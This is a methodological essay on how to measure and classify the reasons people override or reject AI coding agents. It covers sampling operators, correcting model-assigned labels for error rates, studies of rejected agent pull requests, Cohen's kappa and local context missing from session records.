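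Missing answers can still distort the result. If 140 of the 200 operators in a simple random sample reply and 42 of them mention other work in progress, the share among the replies is 30%. The share in the whole sample could be from 21%, if none of the 60 who did not reply had that reason, to 51%, if all of them did. Sending 60 reminders is much more practical than chasing hundreds of missing answers after asking about every override.

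A small team gains little from sampling. Explaining all 40 of the invented team's overrides would take 40 minutes a month. A 10% sample would save 36 minutes but provide only four explanations, so the team should ask about every override.

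## Working out the reason afterwards from the session record

A company that asks operators about a sample of their overrides has no stated reason for the rest. An annotator can try to infer those reasons from the session record, which shows the conversation, the tool calls and what the operator did next. Most annotators are now language models, because people can't read sessions fast enough. One person spending two minutes on each of the 500,000 interruptions in Anthropic's study would need more than eight working years.

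### Sorting interruptions that staff could not read

Anthropic had a Claude model read each of these interruptions with the surrounding session and group them by reason. Because the groups came from the sessions, they could include reasons that someone writing a list might overlook, such as the user already having enough help. But nobody had defined the groups in advance, so it is hard to tell whether the model misclassified a particular interruption.

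Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the sessions. Anthropic describes two general safeguards for its models' classifications: the model could answer "not inferable" or "other", and staff checked its work against internal data where possible. The study's main text gives no accuracy figure for the interruption reasons.

The size of the sample doesn't make up for this. With 500,000 cases, chance variation in the largest group's 32% share is only about 0.1 percentage points, but labelling errors could shift the share much further. They don't cancel out if the model keeps making the same kind of mistake. For example, nearly all the errors in Anthropic's figures for human involvement in tool calls made the figures too high.

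A Claude model that labels interruptions of Claude may also misread a request the same way the agent did, and so mislabel the user's correction as a change in requirements. A company could check for this by having another developer's model label some of the same sessions.

Rare reasons may also disappear. When Anthropic analyzed customers' tool calls, its software automatically dropped groups that were too small. If it treated interruptions the same way, staff might never have seen a rare but serious reason, such as stopping an agent from deleting a database.

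### How SWE-chat labelled pushback

The sessions in *SWE-chat* are public, so its researchers could compare a model's labels with their own. They worked in four steps:

1. **Codebook.** Two researchers used ten messages to settle the definitions of the three kinds of pushback and of non-pushback.
2. **Reference labels.** After labelling 90 more messages separately, they resolved every disagreement by discussion. With the first ten, this gave them 100 reference labels.
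3. **Comparison of models.** For each labelling task they tried 9 to 11 models with two to four wordings of the instructions, and compared the results with the reference labels.
4. **Labelling the whole dataset.** The chosen model read each user message that was not an interruption, along with the conversation before it, and returned a label and a short explanation.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model on pushback. It matched the reference label for 74% of messages when choosing among the four categories, and for 83% when deciding only whether a message was pushback. But the researchers chose Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, which scored 67% and 79%.

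The researchers chose it because of the cost. To label one message, the model has to read the whole session up to that point, so it reads the opening of a 50-message session about 50 times. The dataset has more than 229,000 user messages. They judged two of the Claude models too expensive even to test.

The accuracy figures are rough because they are based on only 100 reference labels. A score of 79 out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 70% to 86%. The scores are probably also slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 100 messages to choose the best wording and to measure its accuracy. Newer models may do better, but a team would need to check that on its own messages.

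If the smaller model's two scores come from the same run, it misclassified 33 of the 100 messages. In 21 of these, it labeled pushback as ordinary conversation or the reverse, and in the other 12 it labeled one kind of pushback as another. The count of failure reports is therefore less reliable than the total count of pushback.

The instructions may bias the labels towards pushback, because they tell the model to lean that way when it is uncertain and the message contains words such as "wrong" or "broken". The model might label "now fix the broken link in the footer" as pushback, though the user may only be assigning the next task. It might also miss a polite correction such as "could we try the other file?", which contains none of the listed words. The researchers warn against taking the labels at face value and recommend further validation before anyone builds on them.

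### Correcting a rate for labelling errors

To correct the 45.7% pushback rate for labelling errors, an analyst needs the model's sensitivity (the share of real pushback that it labels as pushback) and its specificity (the share of other messages that it labels as non-pushback). Overall accuracy is not enough because it combines missed pushback, which lowers the rate, with false alarms, which raise it.

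The observed rate is the pushback the model caught plus its false alarms:

observed = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.85 and the specificity 0.74. The true share of pushback is then (0.457 + 0.74 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.74 − 1) = 0.197 ÷ 0.59, or about 33%. In 1,000 messages, 334 would be real pushback. The model would correctly flag 284 of these and wrongly flag 173 of the other 666, for a total of 457 flagged messages.

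| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected pushback rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.74 | 33% |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 43% |
| 0.74 | 0.85 | 52% |

These values are assumptions, not measurements from *SWE-chat*. Each pair gives an accuracy of about 79% if half the messages are pushback, so a reader can't tell from the accuracy alone whether users pushed back in a third of turns or in more than half. An analyst should replace the assumed values with ones from the model's confusion matrix, a table of true labels against assigned ones.

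Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and calculates a margin of error that accounts for how few human labels there were. If the assumed 0.85 and 0.74 came from 50 pushback messages and 50 others, this method would put the true rate between about 16% and 47%. Labelling more sessions with the same model would hardly narrow that range, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

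Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 880 human labels, split evenly between pushback and non-pushback messages. Lee and colleagues show that an uneven split can be more efficient. Here the false alarms contribute most of the uncertainty, so labeling about 530 non-pushback messages and 220 pushback messages would be enough, 130 fewer than with an even split.

The correction also depends on how well the model separates the two types. If its sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the model is barely better than guessing. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in either figure can change the result greatly.

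### Comparing groups with the same error rates

Measuring a model's error rates once and reusing them for every agent or team saves on expensive human labels, but it can produce the wrong ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case study with biology questions in which a model graded one model's answers much more accurately than another's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with shared error rates, the worse model ranked higher, and the error was not visible in the margin of error.

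The same could happen with overrides. Suppose users push back against each of two hypothetical agents in 40% of turns. The annotating model has a sensitivity of 0.85 for both, but its specificity is 0.85 for agent A and only 0.70 for agent B, whose users write terse messages that sound like complaints. The model would then report pushback in 43% of agent A's turns and 52% of agent B's. Correcting both figures with agent A's error rates gives 40% and 53%, which widens the false gap from 9 points to 13.

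Lee and colleagues found that the formula still works when the share of correct answers differs between the human-labelled sample and the rest of the data. Fiedler accepts this, but only if the model's error rates stay the same, which a team has to check by labelling some messages from each group. With those labels, the team can also take the pushback rate in each group's human-labelled sample and adjust it according to how the model's rate for the whole group differs from its rate for that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, this method was more reliable than reusing one set of error rates, especially when the model was a poor judge.

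### Why maintainers reject agents' contributions

Human annotators also struggle to find reasons in a record. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, often override an agent by closing its pull request without merging it. The discussion is public in open-source projects. Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). The pull requests date from January to July 2025, so they reflect older agents.

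Four studies from 2026 had people read samples of rejected agent pull requests. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) could open 562 of the 600 in their sample. They attributed 228 rejections to a lack of human review, 188 to problems with the pull request as a contribution, such as duplicating other work, and 133 to faults in the code. The other 13 involved licensing concerns or agents that ignored or misunderstood reviewers' instructions. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) used only three groups: agent failures, workflow reasons such as duplicates and inactivity, and unknown.

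| Study | Agent-written rejections examined | No reason found | Most common reason found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | 545 | 69% | Someone chose another solution (9%) |
| *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* | 306, all bug fixes | 49% | Closed automatically after inactivity (17%) |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 41%, counted as "abandoned or not reviewed" | Duplicate of other work (25%) |
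| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | Agent failure of any kind (36%) |

The share of rejected pull requests with no identified reason ranges from a third to more than two thirds, partly because the studies accept different evidence. If a pull request fails its automated tests and a maintainer closes it without comment, Ehsani and colleagues can use their category for failed tests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* has no such category and relies on the review discussion, so its annotators would probably choose "unknown". But a failed test is weak evidence of the reason, since the maintainer may not have wanted the feature anyway.

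Peralta and colleagues also selected their cases differently. They meant to exclude pull requests without human comments, which should have removed many of the unexplained rejections. But they describe many of the remaining unknown cases as closed without comment, so the filter may not have worked as intended.

Pull requests by people are also often rejected without explanation. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* reports that 62% of 109 rejected pull requests by people had no explanation, compared with 69% of those by agents, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates differ more among agents. About half of the rejections for Devin and Claude Code had no explanation, compared with more than 80% for Codex, Copilot and Cursor.

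Some of the rejections are not overrides. Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32% of its rejections. An analyst who counted these as human decisions would overstate how often maintainers rejected Devin's pull requests.

Unexplained cases also limit what the explained ones can prove. Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors, because only 36% of rejections showed a clear agent failure. If every unexplained case were also a failure, the share would be 69%. Their data show that a rejection is poor evidence of a fault, but not that most rejections had some other cause.

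Findings about small categories are even less reliable. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* found a reason for only 155 of its 306 cases, an average of about 11 for each of its 14 reasons. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* lists seven reasons that appeared only for agents. One of these, that the pull request was too large, applied to about eight of 545 agent-written cases. If it were equally common in human-written cases, there would still be about a one in five chance of finding none in a sample of 109.

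One response is to exclude cases with no stated reason before the analysis. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* tests simple rules for doing this, such as dropping pull requests that their authors closed within seven days. The rules save reading time but are sometimes wrong, and the remaining cases represent only maintainers who explain their decisions. *VeeReview* records evidence that was visible before the decision, such as whether a change came with suitable tests, instead of guessing at reasons. This evidence shows what a reviewer could have known, but not what persuaded them.

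### Reasons that never reached the record

Even a better model can't recover a reason that left no trace in the session record. If it must assign a code anyway, it will assign a plausible one. Suppose the engineer in the invented example stops the 14:05 restart and types nothing. If the record shows the migration among the running queries, a model could reasonably infer that the engineer wanted to protect it, but the record would not show the phone agreement. If the migration had not yet started, the model might infer that the engineer thought restarts were too risky.

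The reason for a stop is especially unclear when the user sends no message afterwards. A user who presses Escape and leaves may have received enough help, lost patience or been called to a meeting. Some users whom Anthropic's model put in the "enough help" group may have given up. The user's next action can help explain the stop. A user who commits the agent's code a minute later is more likely to have been satisfied than one who deletes it.

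Sessions that depend on outside systems are the hardest to reconstruct. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt users' intentions from recorded coding sessions so that other agents could attempt the same work, but it rejected sessions whose main result depended on live services or private credentials. The database restart session would be rejected for this reason.

A company can measure how often its model misses unstated reasons by asking a random sample of operators to explain their overrides. It then has the model infer each reason from the rest of the session record, without seeing the explanation, and compares the two. Suppose 60 of 200 sampled operators say they stopped the agent because other work was in progress. The model identifies 33 of those cases, a sensitivity of 0.55, and wrongly gives the same reason for 7 of the other 140, a specificity of 0.95.

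If the model then assigns that reason to 400 of the company's 2,000 overrides, or 20%, the corrected share is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.55 + 0.95 − 1) = 30%, or 600 overrides. The sample alone gave the same figure, but the company could reuse the error rates the next month and ask fewer operators if the work and the log had not changed much. The correction fixes only the total and can't identify the roughly 270 overrides that the model missed or the 70 that it wrongly included, so an investigator looking into a single override still has to ask the operator.

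The log should keep an inferred reason in a separate field from the reason the operator gave, along with the version of the model that inferred it and the line of the session record that supports it. If the model can't cite such a line, the field should read "not stated".

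## Testing whether people apply the categories consistently

People don't always choose the same labels for the same record, but a company that checks a model against human labels is assuming that they would. Given the record of the invented restart, one annotator might choose "went beyond the task" and another "did not check available information". The totals for both codes would then depend on who did the labelling.

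Consistency can mean four different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Question | What to compare | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Do two trained annotators agree? | Codes that two people give the same records, working separately | Unclear definitions, or records with too little detail |
| Does an annotator agree with the operator? | The annotator's code and the operator's own reason | The operator knew something that the record lacks |
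| Do different operators choose the same code for like cases? | Codes that several operators give the same described case | Operators understand the options differently |
| Does one person choose the same code again later? | Codes that one person gives the same record weeks apart | The person's use of the codes has drifted |

Most published figures for AI agents answer only the question about two annotators.

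### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who picked codes at random would still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the annotators agreed on every case, 0 means they agreed only as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that. To estimate chance agreement, an analyst takes the share of cases each annotator put in a category, multiplies the two shares, and adds up the results for all categories. If both annotators call 20% of messages rejections, for example, that category contributes 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that the formula is meant for two annotators who each give one label per case.

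Two annotators labelled pushback in *SWE-chat* using four categories, and they chose the same category for 80 of 90 messages (88.9%). Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.83. This implies that they would have agreed on about 34% of messages by chance, because (0.889 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.83.

The figure is uncertain because it comes from only 90 messages. Its standard error is roughly √(0.889 × 0.111 ÷ 90) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or 0.05, so the 95% interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from 0.73 to 0.93.

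When the researchers merged the three kinds of pushback, the annotators agreed on 85 of the 90 messages and kappa rose to 0.89. Five of the ten original disagreements were therefore about whether a message was pushback at all, and the other five were about which kind. The model that labelled the full dataset matched the reference labels clearly less well than the annotators matched each other, so ambiguous definitions can't explain all of its errors.

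Kappa was lower, at 0.66, when the annotators judged what type of user was behind a session, such as an "expert nitpicker" or a "mind changer". They agreed on 71 of 90 sessions. They agreed slightly less often about what users wanted from a prompt, on 68 of 90, but kappa was higher, at 0.71, because chance agreement was only about 16% for users' intentions, compared with 38% for user types.

The annotators co-wrote the study and had refined the definitions together, so an outsider with only the written instructions might agree with them less often.

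Many studies describe their kappa values with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The scale can't be used to determine whether labels are good enough for a particular decision. Labels with a kappa of 0.7 may be good enough to identify the most common reason for overrides, but not to detect a rise in a small category from 4% to 5%.

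### Rare categories

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on nearly every case. Suppose two annotators label 100 invented overrides as critical or not critical.

| | Annotator 2: critical | Annotator 2: not critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: critical** | 2 | 3 |
| **Annotator 1: not critical** | 3 | 92 |

The two reviewers agree on 94 of 100 cases. But each calls only 5% of cases critical, so the agreement expected by chance is (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95), or 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

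The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which cases are critical. The annotators agreed on only two of the eight cases that at least one of them called critical. If annotator 1 had never used "critical", agreement would have risen to 95% and kappa would have fallen to 0.

However, kappa is unstable when a category is this rare. If annotator 1 had agreed about one more of the cases that annotator 2 called critical, kappa would have risen to 0.52.

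Real labels show the same effect. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports 94% agreement both on whether a chatbot user had implicitly corrected the AI and on whether the user had changed the scope of the request. Kappa was 0.67 for corrections but only 0.32 for changes of scope. Judged by percentage agreement alone, the two labels would seem equally reliable.

Long lists of codes also inflate percent agreement if annotators can choose several codes and an analyst treats each code as a separate yes-or-no decision. With 17 codes, two annotators who each choose a single, different code still agree on the other 15, or 88% of decisions. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people used 17 codes to label errors in agents' saved runs. They agreed on 86.8% of 714 decisions, apparently one for each code in each of 42 runs, but kappa was only 0.47.

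Some researchers use measures that penalise rare categories less. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which tested labels for conversations with a chatbot, adds a prevalence-adjusted kappa for two rare fields. With two categories, this measure is twice the observed agreement, minus 1, so it would be 0.88 for the invented critical overrides. The choice of measure also affected the score in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, where three people coded how flight crews responded to safety concerns. The same labels scored 0.77 on one measure and 0.87 on another.

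Reporting only the higher figure would be misleading. For a rare code, the raw counts are most useful. In the invented example, both annotators chose "critical" for two items, and only one of them chose it for six others.

### Two annotators with the same record

Researchers who code why maintainers reject agents' pull requests have reported kappas from about 0.5 to 0.9. The low end comes from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), in which Watanabe and colleagues studied 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. They started with categories from an earlier study of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Two annotators agreed on 68.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.49, and the researchers had to add categories for rejections that fitted none of the borrowed ones. An organisation that adopts another field's list of reasons should expect similar trouble. When the researchers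 labelled what pull requests were for, they allowed several labels each and reported only raw agreement, 75.8%, so a reader can't tell how much of it was due to chance.

Ehsani and colleagues developed their own categories. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on the first 50 rejections, discussed every disagreement, refined the list and coded 50 more. The final kappa of 0.91 covers all 100. It probably includes revised labels for the first 50, because otherwise even perfect agreement on the second 50 would have raised the average only to about 0.78. If the revised labels all matched, kappa for the second 50 was about 0.82. That is still a large improvement on 0.55, and it is a fairer estimate than 0.91 of how well the refined list works on cases the annotators hadn't discussed. Each annotator then coded another 250 alone, so most rejections were labelled by only one annotator.

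Peralta and colleagues measured agreement of about 0.90 with their three broad groups. Two annotators who both choose "unknown" count as agreeing, so annotators could agree often without learning why the maintainers rejected the pull requests.

Finer categories tend to produce more disagreement. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and different readings of detailed failure types. Agreement between a person and a model on the names of failures later reached 0.72 in one set of cases and 0.81 in another. The paper reports these figures separately from agreement between people, which is good practice because a person who agrees with a model may still disagree with a colleague.

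Annotators agree much more when the record contains everything they need. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small agents three items to choose from and a one-line request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam. A fixed rule triggered an intervention when an agent asked which item the user meant even though only one fitted. People who judged the episodes without seeing the rule's verdicts agreed with them at a kappa of 0.90 to 0.97. Anyone can check such a case by looking at the three items, but annotators have no equivalent way to determine why a maintainer closed a pull request.

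Older evidence from hospitals suggests that reasons are harder to code than events. Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, had two physicians review how clinicians responded to 552 alerts about patients' home readings. The physicians defined the categories together on the records of 100 patients and coded those of the other 62 separately. Their kappa was:

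- 0.96 on whether the clinician had acted;
- 0.85 on which action the clinician had taken;
- 0.45 on the documented reason for leaving the patient's care unchanged.

The same two people read the same kind of record, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop. Sparse documentation probably contributed, since clinicians recorded a reason for only 13 of the 209 alerts after which they made no change.

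Even deciding whether an override happened can require judgement. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a doctor and a nurse checked a sample of medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department, and their agreement on whether the physician had overridden them was 0.82. Raters have also agreed well on whether overrides were appropriate, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, but whether an override was appropriate is a separate question from why the physician made it.

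Detailed records can make causes easier to code. For *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers separately classified 40 investigations. Their agreement was 0.95 on the type of incident and 0.82 on what had gone wrong. An investigation report gives an annotator much more information than a pull request that a maintainer closed without comment.

### The annotator and the operator

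Two annotators can agree on an operator's reason and both be wrong. In the blood pressure study, the reviewing physicians inferred a reason for 106 of the 196 undocumented decisions, for example that the readings were close to the target. Their kappa on whether the record suggested a reason was 0.78. But they worked only from the records, so nobody knows how many of the inferred reasons were the clinicians' actual ones.

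No study of AI agents seems to have compared annotators' codes with the reasons operators gave. The nearest evidence is about emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside readers' labels for posts with the writers' own and found kappas between 0 and 0.45. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which used simulated customer service conversations, agreement between participants and outside annotators averaged 0.21 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Some participants who reported annoyance seemed neutral to the annotators.

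Reasons for overrides may be easier to recognise than emotions, because operators often state them. "You changed the wrong file" needs little interpretation, while a bare "no" gives an annotator much less information.

An organisation can test annotators the same way as a model, by hiding the operator's reason from them. Suppose two annotators agree with each other on 45 of 50 overrides, but each agrees with the operator on only 30. Clearer definitions would probably help little, because the annotators already understand the codes in the same way. They need more information about what the operator knew. The operator's answer can also be wrong, as when Tesla drivers tapped an option at random, so the organisation should ask operators about a few of the mismatches before counting them as annotator errors.

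### Different operators and similar cases

A log can't easily show whether operators use the codes the same way, because they supervise different work. If one engineer chooses "other work in progress" for half of their overrides and a colleague chooses it for a fifth, the reason may be that the first engineer is on call when customers run migrations.

Guo and colleagues gave 20 people the same ten web tasks, which removes much of this problem. But they took the reasons for interventions from participants' own accounts and did not test whether different people would choose the same code for the same event.

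People who watch the same agent may not even agree on when to step in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same instructions and the record of a coding agent's 56 actions. They marked where the agent should have paused, reconsidered its approach or clarified something. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but there was no action that all three flagged. Kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. They also preferred different remedies, with one annotator choosing "clarify" for 13 actions and the other two choosing it for two each.

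The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. One annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, apparently labelling the type of step instead, and had to start again with a clearer brief. The study also covers only one run, which the annotators read afterwards with nothing at stake. It gives a reason to test whether operators agree, but it doesn't show how much they would disagree about why a past override was made.

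A practical test is to give every operator the same written cases and the same menu. Suppose ten engineers read about the 14:05 restart, including the phone agreement. Six choose "other work in progress", three choose "agent misread the problem" and one chooses "too risky". A majority choose the same code, but only 18 of the 45 possible pairs of engineers (15 + 3) agree, or 40%. The three who choose "agent misread the problem" may think the agent should have noticed the migration. If so, the menu mixes what the agent did wrong with what the operator knew, and asking about each separately would work better than more training.

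Operators have more time to think about a written case than about a real one, so they will probably be less consistent in practice than in the test.

### The same person at a later date

How consistently people repeat their own choices depends heavily on the task, and the evidence comes from outside agent research. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), Shvets had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, then repeat the work months later. The second time, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled segments differently in all three. Someone who codes overrides might likewise pick out the same events each time but assign them different reasons.

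People are more consistent when the cases are routine. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one annotator of medieval Latin documents made the same grammatical choices for recurring phrases more than 99% of the time, even when labeling them weeks or months apart. The author calls this an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

A coder can apply categories consistently and still disagree with other coders. For *Dog agility tunnel risks for incidents*, the lead researcher recoded videos of dogs running one course and matched the earlier codes with a kappa of 0.93. Kappa was only 0.56 among a wider group of coders, who labelled other runs.

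Drift matters most when an organisation tracks a trend. Suppose an annotator attributes 20% of January's overrides and 30% of June's to missing information. In June the annotator also recodes a sample from January, without seeing the old labels, and this time attributes 30% of those to missing information. The apparent increase probably comes from a change in how the annotator applies the category.

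The delay must be long enough for the annotator to forget the earlier answers, and the repeated cases should be mixed in with new ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this approach with people who rated how similar two AI responses were. The raters saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, and no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch raters who were not paying attention. For overrides, a record in which the operator states the reason in plain words would serve the same purpose.

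### A test procedure

**Choosing the cases.** The number of fresh cases depends on how precise the result must be. If annotators agree on about 85% of cases and chance agreement is 35%, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly:

| Cases | Interval |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±0.17 |
| 120 | ±0.10 |
| 480 | ±0.05 |

For most teams, 120 cases is a reasonable compromise. At two minutes a case, two annotators would spend eight hours in total. The hypothetical infrastructure team, with 40 overrides a month, could use three months of cases, or use fewer and accept a less precise result.

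A random sample may contain too few cases of a rare code. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) looked for a kind of claim that made up 5.7% of its records, so 100 random records would have contained only about six such claims. It instead used a sample in which half the records were likely claims and half were other records. The labels came from models, but the method works equally well with people. Kappa from such a sample does not estimate agreement across the whole collection, so an organisation should report it separately from the result for a random sample.

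Two annotators should label the same cases separately, and at least one should be someone who did not write the list of categories. Both should see the same record and definitions, but not each other's labels, a model's suggestion or the operator's stated reason. They can practise together on ten or twenty other cases first. The analyst should calculate kappa before the annotators discuss any disagreements, because reconciled labels will overstate how consistently people apply the categories.

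Some researchers object to measuring agreement between people at all. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), two researchers settled codes by consensus. They argue that kappa would measure how ambiguous a definition was at the time rather than the quality of the final definition. This is reasonable if two people discuss every case, but in most organisations annotators will work alone, and any ambiguity left in the definitions will directly affect the counts.

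*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of disagreement patterns. A confusion table shows which codes people mix up. In this invented example, two annotators coded the agent's fault in 100 overrides.

| Annotator 1 ↓ / Annotator 2 → | Did not check | Beyond the task | Technical mistake | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did not check** | 22 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 36 |
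| **Beyond the task** | 2 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| **Technical mistake** | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| **No fault** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| **Total** | 28 | 26 | 22 | 24 | 100 |

The annotators agree on the 77 cases along the diagonal, and kappa is 0.69. Twelve of the 23 disagreements are between "did not check" and "beyond the task". In ten of those, annotator 1 chose "did not check", so the two annotators seem to follow different rules for cases like the restart.

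*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Two people sorted 120 contributions to conversations into five types, and their kappa was only 0.23, even excluding cases that either had marked "none". One person used "synthesis and reframing" 36 times and the other used it 16 times. In 13 cases, one chose that type and the other chose "data provision". A team with this result should rewrite those two definitions first.

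Disagreements in one direction can also bias a total. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) compared a rule's labels for failed coding runs with a person's. In nine cases, the person identified the failure named in the title, where an agent reaches the right code and then spoils it or gets lost, but the rule assigned a label about the scope of the change. The reverse never happened, so the rule probably undercounts that failure by the person's standard.

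Merging "did not check" and "beyond the task" in the invented table would raise agreement to 89% and kappa to 0.82, but the two faults need different fixes. An agent that didn't check needs to run more checks, while one that went beyond its task may need narrower permissions. A better solution is a rule for borderline cases, such as choosing "beyond the task" only if the operator would have objected to the action even with nothing else running. Under this rule, the stopped restart is "did not check" if the engineer would normally have allowed restarts.

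If annotators disagree because the record is too thin, neither merging nor redefining will recover the missing facts, and the log needs another field.

The annotators should test the revised categories on new cases, because they remember the old ones. Once they agree often enough for the decision the labels will inform, they can divide the remaining cases. About one case in ten should still go to both annotators, and each should occasionally reclassify an old case. If agreement falls after a new type of agent or task is introduced, the definitions may need another revision.

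## What reason categories miss about the local situation

Annotators can agree completely on a code that omits the fact that made the operator act. Suppose they all code the invented restart example as "agreement with a customer". The code doesn't show which customer, what the engineer promised or how long the promise lasts. In the log entry, the engineer told the agent not to restart the database before 17:00, but the migration finished at 16:20. The instruction had no purpose for its last 40 minutes, and someone who saw only the code could not have worked that out.

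Such details are part of the local context, meaning facts about the place, time, people and agreements that the operator knows but the record may lack. Researchers have documented several kinds of local context, mostly while studying other questions.

### Kinds of missing context

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied five college advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flags students at risk. For each of 5,269 meetings, the advisers chose what they had done from 20 coded actions, such as telling the student to correct a schedule or see an instructor. They also wrote 1,888 optional comments. The codes recorded the advice, but the comments often mentioned facts behind it, such as money problems or career goals, that were missing from the university's data.

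Some reasons for an override apply only for a day, such as the mismatched refill dates that one physician at the Saudi hospitals cited. Reason codes usually have no expiry date, so a developer who counts them could turn a one-off exception into a permanent rule.

Informal agreements are easiest to trace when people make them during a session with the agent. Tang and colleagues' code for lost context covers cases such as an agent deleting something the developer had asked it to keep, which a reader can check against the transcript. An agreement made by phone doesn't appear there, so studies based on session logs will mostly miss these cases.

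Unwritten conventions cause similar confusion. In a session described in *SWE-WhatIf*, a user asked for a small change to a command-line tool. When the agent started to edit the code, the user rejected the edit and told it to create a branch (a separate line of work in the project's history) first. The user probably took this step for granted. Someone who saw only a rejected edit in the log would likely think something was wrong with the code.

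People also discover preferences by watching the agent. In the web tasks that Guo and colleagues recorded, participants often didn't mention a preference until they saw the agent act against it. For example, they might ask it to buy toothpaste without naming a brand. The code for this, preference misalignment, also covers an agent that ignores a price limit the user gave at the start. A more careful agent could have respected the price limit but could only have guessed the brand. Asking users for every preference in advance may not help, since some people don't think about brands until they see one they dislike.

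An operator's own position can also affect their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. The election is a more likely explanation than a change in the defendants, but no judge would be expected to record it as a reason.

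Following a recommendation may also feel safer than departing from it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with a recommendation changing how risky a decision is for the judge. An engineer with little authority might likewise let a doubtful restart go ahead because the agent had recommended it.

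Workload can have the same effect. Schechtman and colleagues cite a finding by Snyder and others that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. An engineer handling three incidents might miss a restart that they would have stopped on a quiet afternoon, and the log would then contain no override to classify.

Finally, users sometimes stop an agent because of what it did last time. Guo and colleagues found that some users stopped the agent pre-emptively, particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. Their caution may be justified. In Tang and colleagues' data, 52% of sessions contained a breakdown if the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 34% otherwise, though harder projects or stricter developers could also explain the difference. An annotator who reads only the current session may see an operator stop a sensible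 action for no apparent reason.

### One message, two counts

The definition of pushback determines whether missing context appears in the statistics. *SWE-chat* counts messages that supply missing context as pushback, while *SWE-WhatIf* excludes them if the agent could not have had the information.

*SWE-chat* uses its definition to measure how often users have to steer an agent. *SWE-WhatIf* used its own in a study with 16 users, to choose the point from which other agents would replay part of a recorded session. A message that supplies a fact no agent could have known is a poor starting point for comparing agents, because even a better agent would have needed to be told that fact.

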